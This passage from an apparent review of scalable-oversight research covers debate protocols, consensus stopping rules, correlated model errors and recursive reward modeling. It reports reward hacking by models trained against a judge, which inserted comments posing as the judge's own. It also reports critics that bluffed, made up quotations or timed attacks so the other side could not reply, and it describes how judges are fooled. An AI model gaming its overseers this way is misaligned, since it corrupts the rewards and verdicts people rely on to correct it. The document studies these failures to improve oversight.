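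A better judge had a larger effect. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the answers and speeches. The score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank to 3.3 points. When the instructions were also simplified, the advantage fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. A developer with a stronger judge it can trust can get much of the benefit of a critic by using that judge, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where no such judge exists.

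A reader of the summary objected that macro-F1 may favour debate, because judges score higher on it when they approve and reject about equally often, and consultancy makes them approve more. Elasky and colleagues responded with plain accuracy figures, which show smaller but still clear gains for debate of 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

They also added three pairs on olympiad mathematics, where the choice of comparison matters even more. Debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair, 0.746 to 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 with only the answer. For the smaller Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.625 with only the answer, 0.625 with one critique, and 0.575 with a full debate. Comparing debate only with consultancy would have hidden that showing the judge just the answer, which used the least compute, worked as well or better.

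Flawed answer keys can distort such experiments too. In an earlier experiment on a popular programming benchmark, debate seemed to make judges approve 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of its tasks, including one whose tests required three files in the same folder to have the same name.

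### Fact checks that made verdicts worse

A 2026 experiment tested whether a few verifier calls help a debate judge by supplying facts, where a longer debate would supply more argument. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, with 106 questions about their politics and history. Each question came with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asks whether a trade blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival.

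Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both given the description, debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge saw only the transcript but could ask a fact checker a limited number of questions. The fact checker was another copy of the 70B model that had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experiment used two judges, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and three debates per question, or 318 in all. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with rough 95% margins calculated from the number of debates.

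| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% (± 1.5) | 18.6% (± 4.3) |
| 1 | 8.8% (± 3.1) | 21.4% (± 4.5) |
| 2 | 9.4% (± 3.2) | 26.1% (± 4.8) |
| 5 | 5.3% (± 2.5) | 23.0% (± 4.6) |
| 20 | 0.0% (upper limit about 7%) | not tested |

With one fact check, the 70B judge's failure rate rose by 6.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. For the 8B judge, only the 7.5-point rise at two checks exceeds its margin, which is 6.4 points. These margins treat all 318 debates as independent. If the three debates on each question always had the same result, the margins would be 1.7 times as wide, and only the 70B judge's results at one and two checks would still exceed them. However, the judges read the same transcripts at every budget, which makes the differences more reliable than these margins imply.

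The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. A judge with the 5.3% error rate seen with five checks would get all 39 right about 12% of the time, and one with the error rate seen with no checks would do so almost half the time. The perfect score is therefore only weak evidence that many checks undo the harm done by a few.

The transcripts in which the verdict went from right to wrong show two ways a check can mislead. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker called it false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text says that the government paid and does not mention a dispute, but the checker answered "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying.

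In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the checker was right but the judge drew the wrong conclusion. The judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the checker confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the whole argument. With a budget of one or two checks, a single confirmation can outweigh everything else in the transcript. A dishonest debater could exploit this by filling its speeches with true but irrelevant statements, though nobody instructed the debaters in this experiment to do so.

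The setup also left little room for improvement. Without fact checks, the 70B judge was right in 312 debates and wrong in 6. Checks that corrected all 6 errors would still have lowered its accuracy if they had introduced 7 new ones. Harder debates, where the judge's accuracy without checks was closer to chance, might have given the opposite result.

These results do not contradict the theorems, which assume that a debater chooses what the judge reads and that the answer is always correct. In the experiment, the judge had to guess which statement was decisive, and the checker made mistakes. The quotation tools in the two 2024 studies avoided such mistakes because a program that looks for an exact match cannot misread a question. A developer with a small budget for verifier calls could let each debater name one claim to check, which is closer to what the theorems assume, but the experiment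 did not test this.

### More compute for the debaters

A developer can also use the budget to improve the debaters' speeches, but extra compute may increase a debater's persuasiveness faster than its accuracy. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, tested this with best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model produces several versions of a text and keeps the one the judge favours.

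For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, or about 52,500 texts, which cost roughly $500. A weaker model then scored each line of debate by estimating the probability that the solution is correct. The critic tries to lower this score, and the proposer tries to choose the solution that survives criticism best.

Arcadia Alignment could then vary the strength of the selection without writing anything new. If *N* texts are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance that the best of *n* random draws is the text with rank *r* is

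(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* = 1 and an 18% chance when *n* = 10.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. With a critique added, stronger selection raised accuracy instead, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. On grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critique. On formal proofs written for the proof checker Lean, a critique helped, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to approve.

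To test whether the gains came only from the extra tokens, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on code and grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. The better use of tokens therefore depends on the task, and 28 questions are too few to establish which method is better for which tasks.

Choosing the most damaging critiques added almost nothing to accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, additional critiques helped mainly when the score was averaged over them, and choosing the most damaging ones had little further effect except on code with rebuttals. The experiment may also have been too easy to show a benefit, because ordinary critiques already brought accuracy close to its ceiling on some tasks.

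One example suggests why a harsher critique is not always better. A proposer guessed a formula for the length of a random walk on a tree. After one critique that found no counterexample, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that for a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6 and the right answer is 4, and the judge lowered the chance to zero. The formula is wrong, but the right answer for that tree is 5. The judge had to answer in a single token and could not check the arithmetic, so it might also have believed an equally confident mistake about a correct formula. Letting the judge reason before answering changed little in these experiments, except when there was no critic.

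### Effects in training

All the results so far concern verdicts on models that were not being trained against the judge. Elasky and colleagues warn that speeches that don't change verdicts today might still help in training by giving the model more varied attempts to learn from. The opposite is also possible, since training gives debaters many chances to find out what fools the judge. In an encouraging early result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants produced no such gain.

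Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, rewarding it when a smaller, fixed model judged its answer correct.

Without a critic, the model learned to cheat by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Over the same period, the answers led the judge to shorten its written assessments from 3,000 words to 500, even though nobody had reduced its budget.

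When the model also learned to act as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The peak was only slightly higher with a critic than without one, but accuracy stayed near it. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

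The clearest case in which an extra round helped involved a weakened judge. A rebuttal added nothing with the normal judge, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, one critique was better than none, and adding a rebuttal was better still. Training with the rebuttal nearly reached the accuracy obtained with the normal judge and one critique, so the extra round made up for most of the judge's lost computation.

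Longer critiques made the verdicts worse. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge preferred long texts. The main experiments therefore capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will by default produce debaters that fool the judge, unless developers restrict them. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Even under the limit, a critic facing the weakened judge bluffed and made up quotations.

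Another training experiment from 2026 shows how a longer debate can give a critic more room to mislead. It used competition mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model for both debaters and an 8-billion-parameter judge. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, perhaps because a correct answer remained more likely than a wrong one to be approved. The result comes from a single run.

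Results from training and best-of-*N* sampling also differ on whether the critic has to improve. With sampling, Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic was sufficient. In preliminary training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a critic that did not train along with the proposer was no better than having no critic. One explanation is that choosing among 50 solutions puts much less pressure on a fixed critic than thousands of training updates do. A developer who tested a protocol only by sampling could therefore underestimate how much the critic needs to improve.

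### Signal quality or budget

These experiments support the view that signal quality limits debate more than budget size does. A competent judge's verdicts reliably improved after one critique from a model that was better than the judge at spotting errors. Adding a second consultant, two rounds of rebuttal, or one or two unreliable fact checks used some of the budget without reliably improving the verdicts.

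But a good signal also requires tokens. To save money, Arcadia Alignment gave its critics no private reasoning, and they often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Letting such a critic think before it speaks would improve the signal but require a larger budget. The judge's checks use tokens too, so the practical question is often where to spend them. The evidence favours the critic's private reasoning and the judge's own checks over longer speeches, although no experiment has compared all of these on equal budgets.

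The small size of the tasks also limits what we can conclude about rounds. A contest program or a grid puzzle fits on a page or two, and one critique can identify the flaw. The theoretical case for many rounds concerns work far too large for the judge to read. The studies of hidden stories come closest, but their stories are only about 7,000 tokens long, and many of the questions can be settled with a single quotation. No one has yet tested whether a tenth round helps with a dispute over a month of an agent's research.

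Elasky and colleagues recommend a small audit before relying on debate for a new kind of work: labeling some examples, measuring whether the critic beats the judge, and reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections. But a small audit may not be enough. With 976 problems, they could reliably detect differences of 3 to 5 points, which implies that 120 examples would reveal only differences of at least about 9 to 13 points. The audit is also hard to do for work that people cannot label with confidence, which is the kind of work debate was meant to help them judge.

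## Whether agreement between models is a safe reason to stop

The debates described so far mostly ran for a planned number of rounds. Many systems instead stop and accept an answer as soon as several models, or several attempts by one model, agree on it. This rule is called a consensus heuristic. It uses no human time and settles most cases early, so it is attractive when the oversight budget is small. It can fail because more compute would have changed the answer, or because all the models or attempts make the same mistake, which more compute does not fix.

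### Rules that stop on agreement

In self-consistency, the simplest form of voting, a developer asks one model the same question many times, with enough randomness that its reasoning varies, and takes the most common answer. A typical budget is 40 samples per question. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) proposed checking the tally after every sample and stopping once the leading answer seems likely to stay ahead. The rule considers only the two most common answers, and it starts by assuming that every value of θ, the leader's true share of the votes between them, is equally likely.

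1. Draw one answer from the model and add it to the tally.
2. Count the votes *v*₁ for the most common answer and *v*₂ for the runner-up.
3. Compute *C*, the probability that θ is above ½ if θ follows a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution.
4. If *C* is above 0.95, or the tally has reached 40 answers, return the most common answer. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

If the first *n* answers all match, *C* = 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Three matching answers give 93.75%, just short of the threshold, and a fourth raises it to 96.9%, so sampling stops. If one early answer differs, the leading answer needs six votes to one before sampling stops.

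Other rules use the same idea. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) draws answers in small batches and stops when a whole batch agrees. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer variants that also use the model's confidence in each answer, or that divide a shared budget among many questions according to how uncertain each one is.

In multi-agent discussion, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The discussion often ends when they all agree. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but it differs from debate before a judge because no model is rewarded for exposing another's error.

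### When stopping early changes the answer

Ending a best-of-three vote at 2–0 never changes the result, because the third vote cannot overturn it. In a vote of forty between two answers, the result is certain only when one answer has 21 votes. Stopping earlier assumes that the remaining votes would not change the result.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The first three samples will all give the wrong answer in 6.4% of cases. If sampling continued to forty in those cases, the right answer would still win about seven times in ten, so stopping after three matches would usually lock in an error that the full vote would have corrected. Aggarwal and colleagues' threshold requires four matches, which reduces the 6.4% to 2.6%.

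The risk is much greater when the matching answers all come from a single line of reasoning. Some systems interrupt a model at intervals while it is still thinking, ask for its current answer, and stop when several consecutive replies match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule on mathematics problems. None met any of the three standards for accuracy and savings they set in advance. On one problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row, then reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to finish. A rule that required three matching replies would have stopped it after 256 tokens.

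In about one case in nine, a version of the rule that used 32% fewer tokens stopped on an answer the model would later have abandoned. Of these 216 premature stops, 155 kept a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, and only 16 kept a right answer that the model would have lost. Requiring a longer run of matches lowered the share of premature stops to about 7%, but reduced the token savings to only 8%.

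Mo and colleagues found that many early replies were placeholders. Rewording the request for an answer at the same point in the reasoning changed the reply 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 16% near the end. At a saving of 28%, a rule based on the model's confidence at natural breaks in its reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best agreement rule lowered it by 6.0. Stopping early can therefore be reasonable, but repeated answers from an unfinished chain of reasoning are a poor signal of when to stop.

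### Three voters and the trap questions

Even a vote that runs to its full length can be unanimous and wrong. Suppose three voters answer two-choice questions, and each voter is right 87.5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 67.0% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2%. About 0.3% of unanimous answers (0.2 of every 67.2) are therefore wrong.

Now suppose that 90% of the questions are easy, and each voter gets them right 95% of the time. The other 10% have a tempting wrong answer, and each voter gets them right only 20% of the time. Each voter's overall accuracy is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. But the three voters agree on the wrong answer 5.1% of the time and on the right one 77.2% of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong about 6.2% of the time, more than twenty times as often as before.

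| | Independent errors | 10% trap questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter right | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Majority of 3 right | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Majority of 41 right | almost 100% | 90.0% |
| Unanimous answer of 3 wrong | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Unanimous answer of 10 wrong | about 1 in 280 million | 2.0% |

With 41 voters, the majority is right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every trap, so accuracy is slightly lower than with three. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this pattern in real models, where additional votes improved results on easy questions and made them worse on difficult ones. Requiring ten voters to agree screens out some traps, but it leaves 45% of all questions unsettled, and 2% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

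Stopping the three-way vote at 2–0 has a small drawback here too. It never changes the winner, but the third vote might have been different. Answers are wrong 7.5% of the time when the first two votes agree, compared with 6.2% when all three agree. A developer who sends split votes to a person should therefore collect the third vote even when it can't change the winner.

Adaptive stopping rules work as designed on traps. They treat four matching wrong answers the same as four matching right ones, and they correctly predict that the full vote would give the same result. Recent theory makes that prediction more rigorous. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes methods that certify, at any stopping point, that an answer has an absolute majority or is the model's single most common answer, but neither certificate covers whether the answer is true.

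### How often models make the same mistake

The value of a vote depends on how common such traps are. Repeated samples from one model are the least independent, since they share all its training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected by asking models each question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In those cases, the repeated answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller model told to reason step by step was wrong in 28% of the cases where it was equally consistent.

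GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and got only about half of these questions right, so we can infer little from its error rate about how newer models would do on the same test. The result is still relevant to models working at the limit of their ability, where a supervisor most needs a reliable signal. Ding found that agreement predicted correctness in every setting, but only weakly, so it is more useful for deciding where to use extra compute than for deciding which answers to accept.

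Different models might be expected to make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether they do, using

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is how often two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. Independent models would score 0, and identical, fully confident ones would score 1.

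Across 130 models, κ was higher among more accurate models, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Model judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger model from another company 67% correct, although the larger model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). These are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to know why stronger models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend across 349 models. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

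Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what shared errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18. However many similar judges a developer adds, the value cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. The 319 unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases.

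The correct labels in this test were the majority views of 100 human annotators, so some of the "errors" are disputes over wording. But grouping items by how much the annotators disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. A developer therefore cannot find the questions that mislead models just by looking for ones that people find hard.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote, cascade or other method that picks one of their answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail together on only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen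 proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, so a developer has to measure that directly.

Voting can also discard correct answers that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

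Mistakes in an answer key could produce the same pattern, because every model would seem to make the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with 15 small models that estimated quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the models' shared error. The models really did overestimate or underestimate the same quantities, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

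### What discussion adds to a vote

Discussion could in principle fix shared errors, if one model notices what the others have missed. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with voting alone on seven tasks. Five copies of a small model either voted immediately or first spent several rounds reading each other's answers and revising their own. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could see all the others' answers.

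| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The averages make discussion look worse than it usually was. With Qwen, most of the loss came from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and two rounds of discussion reduced that to 76%. On the other six tasks, voting averaged 73.2% and two rounds of discussion averaged 73.4%. With Llama, voting was more accurate even with arithmetic excluded. The additional rounds were not worth the extra inference for either model.

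Choi and colleagues explain this by modeling how beliefs change. Suppose a model's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers from models with the same belief and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the new balls are for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so the share for the right answer stays at 60%. Any single discussion may raise or lower that share, but its expected value does not change, which makes the process a martingale.

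The theorem assumes that models count each other's answers without weighing the reasons, so it shows only that discussion adds nothing when models treat answers as votes. In a further experiment, Qwen's average rose to about 82% when a model kept its answer as soon as it was correct. Applying that rule requires knowing the truth, but the result indicates how much models could gain from better reasoning.

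*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025) reports that models frequently dropped right answers after reading others' reasoning, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a manual review of 100 failed discussions attributed 65 to models reinforcing each other's false assumptions. In another 17, a model had given the right answer but the final selection missed it.

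Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often discussion ends in a false consensus. Three models from different companies discussed 4,158 ten-option questions from professional subjects. They initially disagreed on 1,963, and 469 of those discussions (24%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. At least 1,356 (69%) ended in agreement on the right one, but a developer who sees only that the models finally agree cannot tell whether they are right. Across all the questions, 14.6% of final unanimous answers were wrong, with rates ranging from 5% in mathematics to 32% in law.

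### Large savings on questions with known answers

Defenders of stopping on agreement can cite savings in many experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average across 17 datasets, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the average number of samples fell from 40 to 10 and accuracy from 76.4% to 76.2%. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) stopped sampling when one answer held 95% of the vote. With a maximum of 512 samples per question, this saved more than half the tokens and left accuracy unchanged.

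Continuing after agreement can also make answers worse. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), models classified how parts of an argument relate to each other. Discussing every case improved 249 answers and worsened 236. Discussion helped when the system limited it to the 14% of cases where the first model was least certain. Where that model was confident, most changes were for the worse.

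The evidence on stopping discussions early is more mixed. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had a judge model score how closely three models agreed after each round, and stopped the discussion when the scores gave strong enough evidence of useful agreement. On school mathematics, the discussion ended after about one round, using 4 model calls instead of 15, with accuracy of 97% instead of 99%. That is three times as many errors, but a difference of only about four answers on roughly 200 questions. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the judge's scores did not distinguish correct agreement from incorrect agreement. The rule almost never stopped before its limit of eight rounds and used about twice as many calls as a fixed five-round discussion. Morandi treats this as a useful warning, since a developer who calibrates the rule on labelled questions can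 learn that agreement carries no information in that domain.

A fixed limit on rounds may work as well as a rule that uses the models' answers to decide when to stop. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) found that accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth. A short discussion of fixed length used fewer tokens than two answer-based rules and was at least as accurate. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), it hardly mattered whether discussions stopped at a majority or at unanimity. On one test about contracts, a single model was right 83.4% of the time, while groups of three to seven scored about 80% and used 2.6 to 6 times as many tokens.

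These savings are real, but the usual measure of the loss leaves out the trap questions. Most studies compare early stopping with the full vote or discussion, so when both give the same wrong answer, the measured loss is zero. In the three-voter example, the measured loss from stopping at 2–0 is also zero, although one in thirteen accepted answers is wrong. A reported drop in accuracy of less than 0.1 points is therefore evidence that the shortcut closely matches the longer procedure, but not that either one is safe to trust when nobody knows the answer.

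Agreement is also easier to recognise in benchmarks than in oversight. Numerical answers can be compared directly, but two models that both approve a software change may have checked different things, or nothing. A benchmark's questions also stay fixed, whereas a model trained on its reviewers' approval may drift towards work they all misjudge. If this raised the share of traps in the example from 10% to 30%, 20% of unanimous answers would be wrong, while the reviewers' accuracy on the original test would stay the same.

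### Unlike models, outside checks and random continuation

The obvious remedy is to choose voters that fail on different questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this can achieve. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

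If two models had error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. In one test, which used activation probes, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At these error rates, those correlations would give shared errors on 2.9% and 2.2% of false claims, so using models from different families would remove only about a quarter of the shared errors.

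The measured benefit of mixing model families was smaller still. Across 15 models, both models in a same-family pair accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a different type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, because a less similar model may also be less accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of five models for their differences and compared them with ordinary groups that answered the same number of questions. Under majority voting, the diverse groups gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for the ordinary groups. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the groups did not clearly differ.

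Two different models may still be a better use of compute than many similar ones. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models discuss a question, stop if they agree and otherwise pass it on to a larger procedure. Adding more models to the discussion used more tokens without improving accuracy much. A developer can also vary the reasoning method. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), a model reasons once in words and once by writing a program, and can stop when the two results match. This should catch arithmetic mistakes, but a model that misreads the question will probably misread it both times.

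Checks that do not rely on another vote can catch some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, and this can be proved without knowing the right answer. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The test fails when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers then look the same as agreement on a right answer.

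Wang and colleagues use a set of labelled questions to decide when agreement is strong enough to accept an answer without human review. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them. It then keeps every option above a threshold, which is set on the labelled questions so that the right answer is kept about 95% of the time. If more than one option remains, a person decides, even if the models agree. In the last round, this method flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the unanimous right ones. By these figures, the share of wrong answers among those accepted falls from 14.6% to about 4%, but people have to review 39% of the unanimous cases. A simple rule that required an average probability of 95% did nearly as well. Both methods depend on the models giving some probability to more than one option. In mathematics, where the models were most confident,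 Wang and colleagues' method flagged only 11% of the wrong answers.

A developer can also measure how often early stopping changes the answer by continuing a random share of cases after the models agree. If it changes 1% of answers, 1,000 continued cases should contain about ten changes. Continuing with the same voters cannot reveal the traps, because the additional votes would almost always confirm the wrong answer. To find those, the developer has to check the random sample against a source that is unlikely to share the voters' mistakes, such as a test that runs the code or a person with access to the facts. In the three-voter example, 200 such checks on unanimous answers would find about 12 errors. Independent voters would have produced fewer than one, so even this small sample would show that the voters' agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

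## What depth and repeated grading buy in recursive reward modeling

More votes rarely correct a mistake that all the voters share, since they all answer the same question. Recursive reward modeling instead splits a judgment that is too hard for the supervisor into smaller ones that helper models can make, and splits those again if necessary. Each split requires more model calls, and each level adds another chance for a helper to miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

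### A research paper and its helpers

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A user cannot easily tell whether a long paper deserves a high reward, so the developer might train agents in stages:

1. Agent *A*₁ learns small checks, such as whether a cited source contains a particular figure. The user can rate this work directly.
2. Agent *A*₂ learns to review a whole paper for errors in its facts, logic and sources. The user rates these reviews with help from *A*₁, which checks individual claims.
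3. Agent *A*₃ learns to write the paper. The user reads reviews by *A*₂ and then rates the paper.

At each stage, a reward model learns from the user's ratings. Leike and colleagues also suggest having one agent propose how to divide up an evaluation and a second agent look for aspects the proposal leaves out.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes recursion across training stages and does not count model calls. The number of calls grows quickly if helpers call their own helpers during each evaluation. Suppose the user has one helper each for facts, logic and sources, and each helper divides its task among three more, for four levels of helpers in total. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 calls. In general, *b* helpers per task and *d* levels require *b*(*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1) calls, so two more levels would raise the total to 1,092.

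If each call reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500, the 120 calls cost $3.60 at Anthropic's listed prices for Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluating 100,000 training attempts this way would cost $360,000. With prompt caching, the cost can grow more slowly than the number of calls if the calls reread the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging the whole list at once. With caching, separate calls cost only 1.6 times as much for one model and 1.8 times as much for another.

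Calls on the same level can run at the same time, so the delay depends mainly on the number of levels. It can still grow very long if the models control when to call helpers. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested models that answer questions by calling copies of themselves. One level of recursion raised a model's accuracy on a hard test from 0% to 42%. On a simple search task, two levels increased the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 100% to 70%. The study used only 20 questions per condition and tested how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers.

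### How errors move up the tree

Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next. That depends partly on how the helpers divide the work. Suppose the paper cites one invented source, and checking it falls to one of the 81 helpers at the bottom. That helper has to notice the problem, and three helpers above have to pass the warning on. If each does its part 95% of the time, the warning reaches the user 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

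A wider tree produces more false alarms. If each of the 81 helpers wrongly flags a sound passage 1% of the time, a flawless paper has a 56% chance of receiving at least one false warning. Helpers higher in the tree can discard such warnings, but if they do so too readily, they will also discard real ones.

Leike and colleagues mention ensembles, in which several agents do the same task, as one remedy. If three copies perform every task and the majority decides, a 5% failure rate falls to 0.7%, provided the copies fail independently. The warning then gets through 97% of the time, but the tree needs 360 calls. If the copies always fail together, the extra 240 calls don't improve reliability.

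### Cutting the tree short

Stopping after two levels reduces the 120 calls to 12. Each of the nine helpers at the bottom then has to check nine times as much text as a bottom helper did before. But only two helpers have to handle the warning, so the shorter tree does better if the lower one notices the invented source more than 86% of the time (0.95³). Extra levels are worth the additional calls only when smaller tasks are easier by enough to make up for the warnings lost on the way up.

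A developer can also cut whole branches, for example by never checking sources. This does more harm in training, because an agent can then invent sources without losing any reward.

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers. They worked with the papers' authors to divide each replication into a tree of requirements. Together, the trees end in 8,316 requirements, each of which an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, while a model judge based on o3-mini graded it for about $66.

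Removing the branches for running the code and matching the results cut the grading cost by about 85%, but one agent's scores on this reduced version correlated only weakly with its scores on the full one (*r* = 0.48). In a preliminary test on a single submission, stopping at the third level did less harm, cutting the cost about tenfold with a slight loss of accuracy.

The choice of judge also mattered more than the amount spent. Starace and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with human graders by F1 score. GPT-4o scored 0.73 at $120 per submission, while o3-mini scored 0.83 at $66. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that one judge can be less accurate than another at every level of spending.

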